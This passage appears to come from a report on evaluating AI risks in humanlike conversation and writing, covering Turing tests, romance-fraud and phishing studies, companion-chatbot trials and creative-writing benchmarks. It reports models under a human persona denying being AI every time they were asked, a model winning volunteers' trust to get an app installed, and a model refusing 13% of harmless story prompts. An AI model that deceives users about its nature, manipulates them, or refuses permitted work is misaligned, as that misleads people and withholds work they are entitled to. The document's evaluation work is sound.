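| System | Prompt | Length of game | Judged to be the human |
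|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Plain | 5 minutes | 38% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 minutes | 17% |

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the judges were trying. Judges who guessed would have picked it as the human half the time. The judges still picked it over a real person in nearly a quarter of the short games, which suggests that the human witnesses were not always convincing.

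The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Because the prompt is a form of elicitation, 73% is the better estimate of what a determined impostor could achieve, while 36% is closer to what the model manages without help. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so. This weakness is not much of an obstacle to misuse, since a paragraph of instructions made up for it.

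### What a score above 50% means

A judge guessing at random would produce a score of 50%. Llama's 56% was statistically indistinguishable from that, so Llama passed in the ordinary sense that judges couldn't tell it from a person. GPT-4.5's 73% shows that judges could tell the two witnesses apart but usually mistook the model for the human, so reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73% of the time.

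Judges tended to pick witnesses as human because they made small typing errors, didn't know things and answered informally. A model with the right persona does all of this, which helps to explain why judges mistook it for a person. The test therefore measures how well a model matches people's idea of a stranger online. That idea may change as people get used to chatbots, so the same model could later score lower than it did in 2025.

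The pass mark also depends on the number of witnesses. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier two-party test in which GPT-4, with its best prompt, was judged human 49.7% of the time. Real people were judged human only 66% of the time, but GPT-4 still failed, with a score that would have been a pass in the three-party version. The 77% that Bengio and colleagues cite for GPT-4o is hard to compare with the 21% it scored as an older baseline in Jones and Bergen's experiments, because scores depend on the prompt and on whether the judge has a real person alongside for comparison.

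Judges still could not reliably tell the model from a human when conversations were three times as long. GPT-5's 59% rate of being judged human should not be read as a decline from GPT-4.5's 73%, because different people judged the two models in games of different lengths. Students did slightly better than Prolific participants, possibly because the students could ask about their campus.

The test was harder for the model than real fraud in one respect, because the judges knew that one witness was a machine, while a person who gets a friendly message from a stranger has had no warning. But it was easier in another respect, because the model only had to make small talk, and a fraudster eventually has to ask for something.

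### Finnish judges, group chats and old friends

Jones and Bergen tested English speakers in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is much less Finnish text to train on and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Each judge sent written questions to a person and the model, saw both answers at once and guessed which was which after each pair. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and too uncertain to count in three.

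Colloquial language misled the judges most. In 23 rounds, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a human had written the answer, and they were right in two and wrong in 15. They did somewhat better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models. Clumsy language usually gives away human impostors in the same game, so the judges were relying on a clue that works well against people.

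Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that might have helped the judges. So by 2026, a model could write the kind of guidance that Bergen thought people had to provide, although someone still had to ask for it.

The researchers decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This standard is lenient with only 36 games. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. The upper end corresponds to being right 68% of the time. The result is good evidence that Finnish judges can't reliably detect the model, but it can't establish that they do no better than chance.

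A propagandist may want to fake a group of people rather than a single friend. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to pick out human group discussions from ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. They succeeded 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups in which every participant both judged and answered. Some models still passed as human, and some of the mistakes surprised the researchers.

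Imitating a particular person is harder. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and recruited the author's friends and colleagues as judges. The judges picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten further rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and judges picked the system seven times. Neither result differs significantly from guessing, but with 20 rounds the judges would have had to be right at least 15 times for a significant result.

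The rules also favoured the impostor. Everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges would not ask what they had given the author for the author's last birthday. Outside the test, a suspicious relative could ask that question. Wellyanto and colleagues cite other research, which found that imitations of a specific person fooled strangers much more easily than acquaintances.

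### A week of building trust

In romance-baiting fraud, criminals spend weeks befriending someone by text and then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust, and senior staff then took over to extract the money. Criminals would therefore save the most labour by automating the befriending stage. The interviews also indicated that many of these groups already use language models.

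To compare a model with human operators, the researchers told volunteers that they would get to know two people over seven days, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day. One was a language model. The conversations stayed platonic, and on the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% installed it when the model asked and 18% when the human did. The volunteers also reported more trust in the model (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One said talking to it had been "almost addictive".

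The result for trust is stronger than the result for the app. The app percentages correspond to about ten people who did as the model asked and four who did as the human asked. Because every volunteer received both requests, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if all four of those who did as the human asked also did as the model asked. The partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool.

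The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so outperforming them is weak evidence that a model would outperform a professional fraudster. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, so the study doesn't show how many people would have answered a stranger. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. On the other hand, volunteers from a university community may be more alert to online deception than the people criminals usually target.

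When the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But the volunteers were then in much the same position as the judge in a three-party Turing test, who knows that one of two partners is a machine and has to pick it out. By that standard the model did very badly, scoring 9%, yet the volunteers had trusted it more than the human. So a developer whose model fails the Turing test can't conclude that it is useless for fraud, because victims don't start out looking for a machine.

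Gressel and colleagues also tested whether models would admit to being AI under the same human persona. They asked three commercial models five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted it in 300 attempts. Three companies' content filters failed to flag any of the romance-baiting conversations. Each message looks like ordinary friendliness, and the harm lies in where the conversation is going, so a filter that looks for explicitly harmful content will miss it.

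### Four weeks with ChatGPT

People who use a chatbot for companionship already know that it is software, so the question is how using it affects them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (free, personal or impersonal). A personal conversation might be about what the participant was grateful for, and an impersonal one about how history had shaped technology.

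Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, gives the research questions the team registered beforehand. They concern the effects of voice and topic, both of which the researchers controlled.

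Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues point out that a holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect.

The cleanest result is that people used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Because people were randomly assigned a version, the more engaging design almost certainly caused the extra use. This finding is useful to companies that want customers to stay longer, and it is a reason for evaluators to test each version of a product separately.

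The effects on wellbeing are less clear. Compared with text, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation. The published estimates of the differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04, tiny on a scale from 1 to 4 where people's starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77.

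These estimates also adjust for daily use, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives against comparing different sorts of people. The engaging voice made people talk for longer, so someone who used it for four minutes a day was a light user for that group, while someone who typed for four minutes a day was about average. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would have avoided the problem.

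### Why heavy users were lonelier

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, spent less time with others and were more dependent on ChatGPT. This doesn't establish that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Their average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28.

An invented example shows how this choice alone can produce the pattern. Suppose that the chatbot has no effect on anyone and that 200 of 1,000 participants are having a bad month, with a loneliness score of 3.0, while the rest score 2.0. Half of the people having a bad month become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others. The heavy users are then 100 people having a bad month and 80 others, with an average score of 2.56. The remaining 820 participants average 2.12, so heavy users are lonelier by 0.43 points.

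Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but this doesn't account for events during the study. For example, a participant whose marriage broke down in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt worse because of the breakup. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so that measurement may already include part of the effect.

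Surveys also have difficulty establishing cause. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) reports that, among regular users of companion chatbots, those who used them more had fewer social contacts, but that the cause could run either way, since people may turn to chatbots to fill an existing gap. Longer sessions had no significant direct link with loneliness, but neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, had a strong one.

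A trial can give better evidence about the effects of a worrying behaviour by randomising that behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults, a sample designed to be representative of the population, talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. They also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional or political subjects and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

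Because participants are assigned to models at random, a difference in attachment between the groups can't come from lonely people choosing the most affectionate model. A separate test with 297 people had checked that the steering changed the model's affection in even steps without making its language less coherent. The trial leaves out people who talk to a companion for four hours a night, since it never required more than ten minutes of conversation a day. An evaluator could study heavy use by paying randomly chosen people to use a companion much more, which an ethics committee might reject, or by paying existing heavy users to stop for a month.

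Some effects may depend on the user. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) proposes that people who long for company will treat the chatbot as more human, and that using it will then affect their other relationships more. The researchers randomly assigned people to three weeks with a companion chatbot or to a control condition. They could not randomly assign a longing for company, so the evidence for that part of the explanation is correlational.

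### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports some of the better evidence that companions help. Over seven days, participants felt less lonely after each day's session than before it, and on four of those days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. They also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

Loneliness fell in the control group too, perhaps because people found the researchers' daily questions caring. Without that group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement. The analysis covers only people who completed all seven days, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who found the chatbot annoying. A chatbot that relieves loneliness for an hour could also still harm people over a year of regular use.

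In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen followed 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, using diaries and interviews. Participants reported better wellbeing, fewer symptoms of mental illness and new social skills. Some gained the confidence to wait for a human partner who would treat them well. They also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't give up and said they had become less interested in dating people. Four of the 16 suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

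With 16 people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common these outcomes are or what caused them. But it does show that the same person can feel better, learn something and withdraw from other people, so an evaluator should report each outcome separately instead of combining them into a single score for "harm".

Reports of suicide or psychosis after chatbot use also need to be compared with the base rate. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, a population of 700 million would have about 1,300 suicides a week even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before. A transcript in which the model encouraged the person is much stronger evidence than the timing, but it still doesn't show what would have happened without that encouragement. Claims in a lawsuit remain allegations unless a court rules on them, even if the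 case settles.

### Scripts and clinicians

A company can't wait for a four-week trial each time it changes a model, so it also needs tests it can run in an afternoon. Sycophancy, emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions are worth testing for over many turns. In a multi-turn script, the tester writes the user's side of a conversation in advance and sends it to the model line by line.

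To test for sycophancy, a tester might script a user who asks whether antibiotics cure a cold and then rejects the correct answer four times, more irritably each time and without giving a reason. The score is the point at which the model abandons the correct answer. The tester also needs a script in which the user correctly objects to a model's error, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get the best score.

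Emotional reliance is harder to score. Suppose a user mentions that he has cancelled dinner with his sister to keep talking. A warm reply may be good for him, so counting affectionate words would penalise kindness. The rater should look for replies that make it harder for him to leave or that put the chatbot above his sister. In a test for delusions, the user might begin by describing an odd coincidence and end up convinced that a newsreader is sending him messages. A model can fail by agreeing with him or by offering new "evidence" for his belief without fully agreeing.

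Long scripts matter because small failure rates accumulate. If a model reinforces a delusion in 2% of its replies, a test of single replies will make it look safe. Over 50 replies, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, if failures are independent. They probably aren't, because once the model has agreed with a strange belief, its agreement becomes part of the input for its next reply and may make it more likely to agree again.

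A tester can send every model the same scripted user messages, but the later ones may make no sense after an unexpected reply. A second model playing the user can respond naturally, but each tested model then has a different conversation. The tester can also take a long conversation that has already gone wrong and ask each model only for the next reply. This takes little compute, makes the models easy to compare, and tests whether a model can recover, but it doesn't test whether the conversation would have gone wrong with that model from the start.

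Psychiatrists and psychologists can help rate the replies, because the dangerous ones are often soothing. Someone without training may prefer a reply that agrees with a frightened user over one that gently questions the user's belief. At least two clinicians should rate each reply without seeing each other's scores or the model's name, and the developer should publish how often they agreed. If they differ on a third of the replies, a gap of a few percentage points between two models is weak evidence that one is safer.

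### From a weekly share to a number of people

Scripts measure how a model behaves with invented users. To find out how many real users are in difficulty, a developer has to examine real conversations, in practice with automated classifiers. OpenAI estimated in this way in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, or 490,000 people out of 700 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

When a condition is this rare, even a very accurate classifier can give a badly wrong estimate of how common it is. If the classifier finds 80% of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania, and flags 0.07% of all users, the formula for correcting an LLM judge's errors gives the true share of such users for any false alarm rate. The false alarm rates in this table are invented.

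| False alarm rate | True share of users | Number of people | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088% | 612,000 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.075% | 525,000 | 86% |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 175,000 | 29% |
| 0.07% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the third row, the classifier wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000. It is right about 99.95% of unaffected users, yet most of the people it flags are unaffected, and the true number is about a third of the headline figure. If it wrongly flags one in 1,430, the entire 0.07% could be error. With no false alarms, the headline figure is too low, because it leaves out 122,000 affected people whom the classifier missed.

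To be 95% confident that the classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.01%, clinicians would have to review about 30,000 unaffected users and find that it had flagged none of them. If they reviewed fewer users and found no false alarms, the number of affected people would still be very uncertain.

It also matters whether the classifier examines users or conversations. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 20,000, someone who has one conversation a week has a 0.005% chance of being flagged by mistake that week, and someone who has 20 has about a 0.1% chance. Heavy users would then appear more disturbed than light users even if they were equally well.

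A weekly share also doesn't give the number of people affected in a year. If 490,000 people showed signs each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 490,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 25 million, if they were different people each week. The developer can find out which figure is closer by following accounts over time, though that means keeping sensitive records about people who may be ill.

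Even an accurate count of users in crisis wouldn't show how the model affects them, because some were ill before they started using it. A new version could also appear safer only because many healthy people had signed up, lowering the share of users in crisis. To judge the model, the developer should take the conversations in which a user shows signs of a crisis and measure how often the model's replies make matters worse.

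## Testing creative and deceptive writing

People who read a fake news story may never talk to the model that wrote it, so evaluators can test writing more simply than conversation, by showing people a finished text. They still have to decide what to measure, because the quality of a text doesn't determine whether it has any effect or how much damage it does.

Literary skill mostly contributes to other harms. A fraudster needs an email that looks like ordinary office mail, and a beautifully written one might put the recipient on guard. Skill does direct harm in the book market, where a model's novel can take a sale from a human novelist. It may also do slower harm if millions of people rely on the same few models and begin to write alike. In fraud and propaganda, quality matters only as far as it changes what readers believe or do, so evaluators need to measure the quality of the writing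 separately from what it enables.

### Asking readers which text is better

In a blind comparison, readers see two texts without knowing who wrote them and choose the better one. This is more reliable than asking for marks out of ten, because some readers mark more generously than others. Both texts should answer the same brief at a similar length, or readers may prefer the longer one because of its length.

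Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. For each of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, three of the writers wrote an imitation of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, with 20 samples of the author's work and a description of the passage to write. For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete books, leaving out the passage to be imitated. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific judged the results, but no writer judged their own work.

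| Model | Readers | Chose the model's text as closer to the author's style | Chose the model's text as better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Experts | 29% (odds ratio 0.16) | 27% (0.13) |
| Prompted only | General readers | 51% (1.06) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Experts | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

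The percentages for the prompted models follow from the odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. The odds ratio divides the odds that readers chose the model's text by the odds that they chose the human's. Because each reader had to choose one or the other, this squares the ratio between the two choices. Experts judging style chose the fine-tuned model 74% of the time, or 2.85 times as often as they chose the human, and 2.85 squared is about 8. Similarly, the paper describes an eight-fold preference for human writing over the prompted models, but the preference was closer to three to one.

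Fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, and here it reversed the experts' verdict. It seems to have worked partly by removing habits such as using clichés. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. An evaluator who had tested only the prompted models with expert readers would have concluded that the models posed little threat to professional writers.

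Experts also agreed with each other more often than general readers did. Based on the published agreement scores for the prompted models, two experts would pick the same text as better written about 77% of the time, compared with about 55% for two general readers. General readers' average preference is therefore a real but weak tendency among people with very different tastes.

The study measured imitation over about a page, and its human writers earned $75 an excerpt for writing in someone else's voice. Each fine-tuned model produced only one excerpt, so the results for fine-tuning rest on 30 texts. All three models are now old, so the experts' rejection of prompted text is the finding most likely to have changed. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages. But as FlowingData (2026) points out, short,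 isolated passages don't require the coherence that a longer piece does.

The direct harm to authors depends on sales. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the human writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include editing the raw text into a book. Readers in the experiment didn't know which texts were AI-generated and didn't pay for any of them, so the study can't show how many would buy the cheaper book if they knew AI had generated it.

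### How benchmarks rank models

Expert readers are too slow and expensive for comparing dozens of models, so most creative-writing benchmarks use LLM judges. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes one in which each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motive. Seven models graded each story on 16 questions, and the benchmark averaged their grades into a score from 0 to 10. The shared elements and similar lengths made the stories easier to compare, but requiring the elements also rewarded models for fitting in ten assorted items, which is not what most people want from a story.

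The benchmark has since replaced its marks with pairwise ranking. Judges compare two stories written for the same elements, and a statistical model turns thousands of these comparisons into one rating per model. The ratings are relative, with an average of zero. Suppose three models have ratings of 2, 0 and −2, and a stronger model joins at 4. The average is now 1, so the original three drop to 1, −1 and −3, even though their stories haven't changed. Developers can use such ratings to compare models, but not to set a fixed safety threshold. Epoch AI stopped updating its page after the August 2025 scores and labels the benchmark as flawed.

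EQ-Bench Creative Writing, another popular ranking, uses 32 prompts, each run three times. According to CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades the texts and then compares them in pairs. The benchmark corrects for length, the order in which the judge sees the texts, and verbose or incoherently poetic writing. None of these corrections prevents the judge from favouring text that resembles its own.

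Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's automated judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. In one example, professional writers preferred a plainer story from Gemini 3 Flash, but the judge preferred one with four metaphors in its first five sentences and even rated it better at avoiding clichés. Surge supplies human raters, an alternative to automated judges, and runs a rival leaderboard, so the 43% figure needs independent support.

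*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models as judges of texts matched for length, grammar and factual accuracy. On average, 53.9% of their choices matched people's preferences, barely better than guessing. The best model trained specifically to predict preferences reached 81.8% on English texts, so the weakness comes from using general chat models as judges, and developers can partly fix it with specialized training.

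Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared an automatic judge with human readers on 100 human-written and 100 AI-generated stories. Readers gave the two groups similar average scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, and scores that are all the same can't be used to rank models. Even among the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise had almost no relation to readers' scores (a correlation of 0.01).

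LLM judges are better at checking whether a text follows instructions than at judging its quality. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a judge and a human reviewer favoured the same text in 63% of 30 pairs for following instructions, but in only 40% for quality. Ties were allowed, so agreement by chance would be below 50%. When the researchers reversed the order of the texts, the judge made the same choice on quality 83% of the time. Its quality judgements were fairly consistent but differed from the reviewers', so repeating the test would not correct the difference.

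### Propaganda and false news

To measure what writing enables, evaluators have to observe readers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 to test articles written by GPT-3, now a very old model. Their baseline was six real propaganda articles from covert campaigns that were probably linked to Russia or Iran, and GPT-3 wrote three articles on the subject of each one. The researchers measured the share of people who agreed with the article's main claim, which in some cases was false.

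| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Edited prompt, best of three articles on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 points compared with no article, but the original propaganda raised it by more. For a propagandist who already had writers, the benefit would have been saved labour, since the model needed only a sentence or two from the original and some examples of style. The 52.7% figure overstates what a person could achieve by picking the best draft, because the researchers identified the best drafts from readers' answers, which a propagandist wouldn't have in advance.

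Readers found GPT-3's articles at least as well written and trustworthy as the originals, but GPT-3's articles persuaded slightly fewer people. The originals were a low standard for writing quality, since only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written.

An experiment on false tweets also found a small difference between human and GPT-3 writing. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes how Spitale and colleagues asked 697 people to tell true tweets from false ones. Participants scored 0.92 on false tweets written by people and 0.89 on those written by GPT-3. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but participants were asked to look for falsehoods, which is easier than noticing them while scrolling.

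Evidence from a real campaign suggests that language models can help propagandists publish more. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a political slant, and daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, so the model may not account for the whole increase in output.

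Most of these articles served to make the site look like a working newspaper. The site then published a dozen or more invented stories, including one about yachts that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated. A test of how far one AI-written article shifts opinion would miss this use, because the false story benefited from the large number of articles around it.

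The operators seem to have cared little about polish. DC Weekly published some articles with the model's notes about the required slant still in them. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) found similar leftovers, along with heavily repeated text, in French articles attributed to the influence operation Storm-1516. This shows that propagandists use language models, but not whether readers believe the articles.

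### Personalised phishing

Researchers running a phishing test can record whether people click a link without asking for anyone's opinion. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 people recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. The tool that produced the James Chen email described earlier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the personalised AI messages.

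| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adjusted to pass email filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by the model | 54% |
| Written by the model, with human corrections | 56% |

The paper's headline comparison is between 54% for the model's emails and 12% for spam, a rise of 350%. But the spam was a weak baseline, and the human experts, who sent one well-aimed message to their whole group, also reached 54%. The model had no measured advantage over the experts, though with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 27 points in either direction.

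The clearest uplift was in time saved. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write a personalised email by hand, while the automated version cost about four cents. Models can also help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, however, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make an inbox unusable.

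Personalisation seems to make messages somewhat more persuasive. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages with four levels of personal detail. The most personal messages scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personal, on a 100-point scale. With each added level, the odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28%. Participants stated these intentions while looking at a message for a study, and a busy employee might click more readily or never open the message.

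People's stated intentions do not always predict their behaviour. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised studies with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on behaviour but AI had less effect on stated intentions.

### Better writing with no more clicks

This invented example shows how a quality score can mislead. A company asks a person and a model each to write a test email, then sends each email to 1,000 employees. Separate panels of 1,000 readers rate how well the emails are written.

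| | Human email | Model email | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 100 | 60 | 68 | +8.0 (5.8 to 10.2) |
| Employees who clicked | 120 of 1,000 | 118 of 1,000 | −0.2 points (−3.0 to 2.6) |

The rating intervals assume a standard deviation of 25. Readers clearly prefer the model's writing, but it produces no detectable increase in clicks. Perhaps 700 employees in each group deleted the email because they didn't recognise the sender, and another 180 opened it but didn't need what it offered. Better prose couldn't have changed either decision. Heiding and colleagues' participants also named the sender most often as a reason for suspicion.

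The click result is still consistent with a rise of up to 2.6 points, which would matter to someone sending a million emails. If the model's version costs almost nothing to write, the sender can also reach more people at the same click rate, so the risk can grow even if neither measurement changes.

Ratings and effects also differ in experiments on news. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labelling an article as AI-generated made readers think it less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite partisan headlines to make them more acceptable to the other side. The rewrites helped with human readers, but tests on readers simulated by the model overstated the benefit.

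### Fiction and content rules

A novelist who asks for a poisoning scene needs the victim's confusion, the murderer's calm, and perhaps the name of a poison, but not the dose or how to obtain the poison. A content rule can therefore allow a model to depict the crime but not to give details that would enable someone to commit it. An evaluator can check the model's scene by removing the story and asking whether the remaining information would help a poisoner more than an ordinary encyclopedia would.

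That check works less well when the text itself can do harm. If the novel is about a con man, a convincing letter from him is also a usable scam letter, and a fictional demagogue's speech can be read out at a real rally. Making the letter unconvincing would spoil the book. It is more useful to check whether the user wants the text tied to a real target, for example with a real bank's name and the recipient's employer, which the plot rarely needs. Even this has exceptions, since satirists write about real politicians. And as Heiding and colleagues observe about phishing, a good fraudulent email may differ from an honest one only in the sender's intention, which the model can't detect.

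Fictional framing can weaken a model's safeguards, so evaluators should test harmful requests both with and without it. They should also test requests for harmless fiction, because wrongly refusing them harms writers in ways a safety score doesn't measure. If 20 of 10,000 requests for fiction are attempts to obtain something dangerous, a filter that stops 90% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest would block 18 dangerous requests and 499 harmless ones. The writers refused would disproportionately be those writing about crime, war or abuse, sometimes from their own lives.

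Models also refuse prompts in benchmarks that aren't designed to test for risk. In a 2026 run of the story benchmark with ten assigned elements, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of 400 prompts, or 13%. The model still ranked third because the ranking used only the stories it completed. A writer using that ranking to choose a model would not learn how often it refuses to write a story.

A developer could also limit imitation of living authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that models should decline to write imitations that are not parodies, but admit that users can avoid such a rule by rephrasing their requests. The rule would protect authors' income more than readers' safety, and it would require a model to recognise parody, which even human judges disagree about.

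### Loss of variety

A writer who accepts a model's suggestions may produce a better story that is also more like other writers' stories. An evaluator can't detect this unintended harm from a single text, and has to collect many texts on the same subject, written with and without a model, and measure how similar the texts in each set are to one another.

Controlled studies summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, have found that using a language model can make different people's writing and ideas more alike. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people became less diverse when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that giving writers access to a model's story ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. A blind comparison of single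 stories would have shown only the improvement. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to generate ideas felt more productive, but their ideas converged as a group.

Switching to another company's model may not help much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers converge. The paper also links the loss to training on human feedback. Automated judges could worsen the loss, because a model trained on the verdicts of a judge like the one Tutone and colleagues tested would learn to write more of what already earned full marks.

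Evidence from outside the laboratory is broader but less conclusive about the cause. Sourati and colleagues analysed the effect of language models on 880,000 texts and found that the core content survived but the writing became more uniform and less complex. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reports that style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. Journals' rules, online trends and changes in who is writing could account for some of that decline.

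How much the loss matters depends on the kind of writing. Uniform abstracts may be easier to read, and help with standard English can help a scientist's work get judged more fairly. Uniform stories or political arguments are a greater loss, because people read them partly for views that are new to them. Experiments so far mostly compare people who get a model's help on a single task with people who don't. To find out whether writers lose their own styles, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and then ask them to write without the model.

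## Estimating real-world harm from test results

Persuasion trials measure what happens after a person starts talking to a model. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues point out that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, and that most trials test only acceptance. To estimate harm, an evaluator also has to ask how many people would talk to the model without being paid, how long the effect would last, how opponents would respond, and what would have happened without the model.

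### From one conversation to a million people

Suppose a campaign invites 1,000,000 people to discuss a referendum with a chatbot. Of these, 2% finish a conversation, 3 in 100 of those who finish change their position because of it, and 40% of the changes last until the vote. The number of people changed is

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 240

Now suppose that half of the million already talk to the model every day, and that it argues the same case to them:

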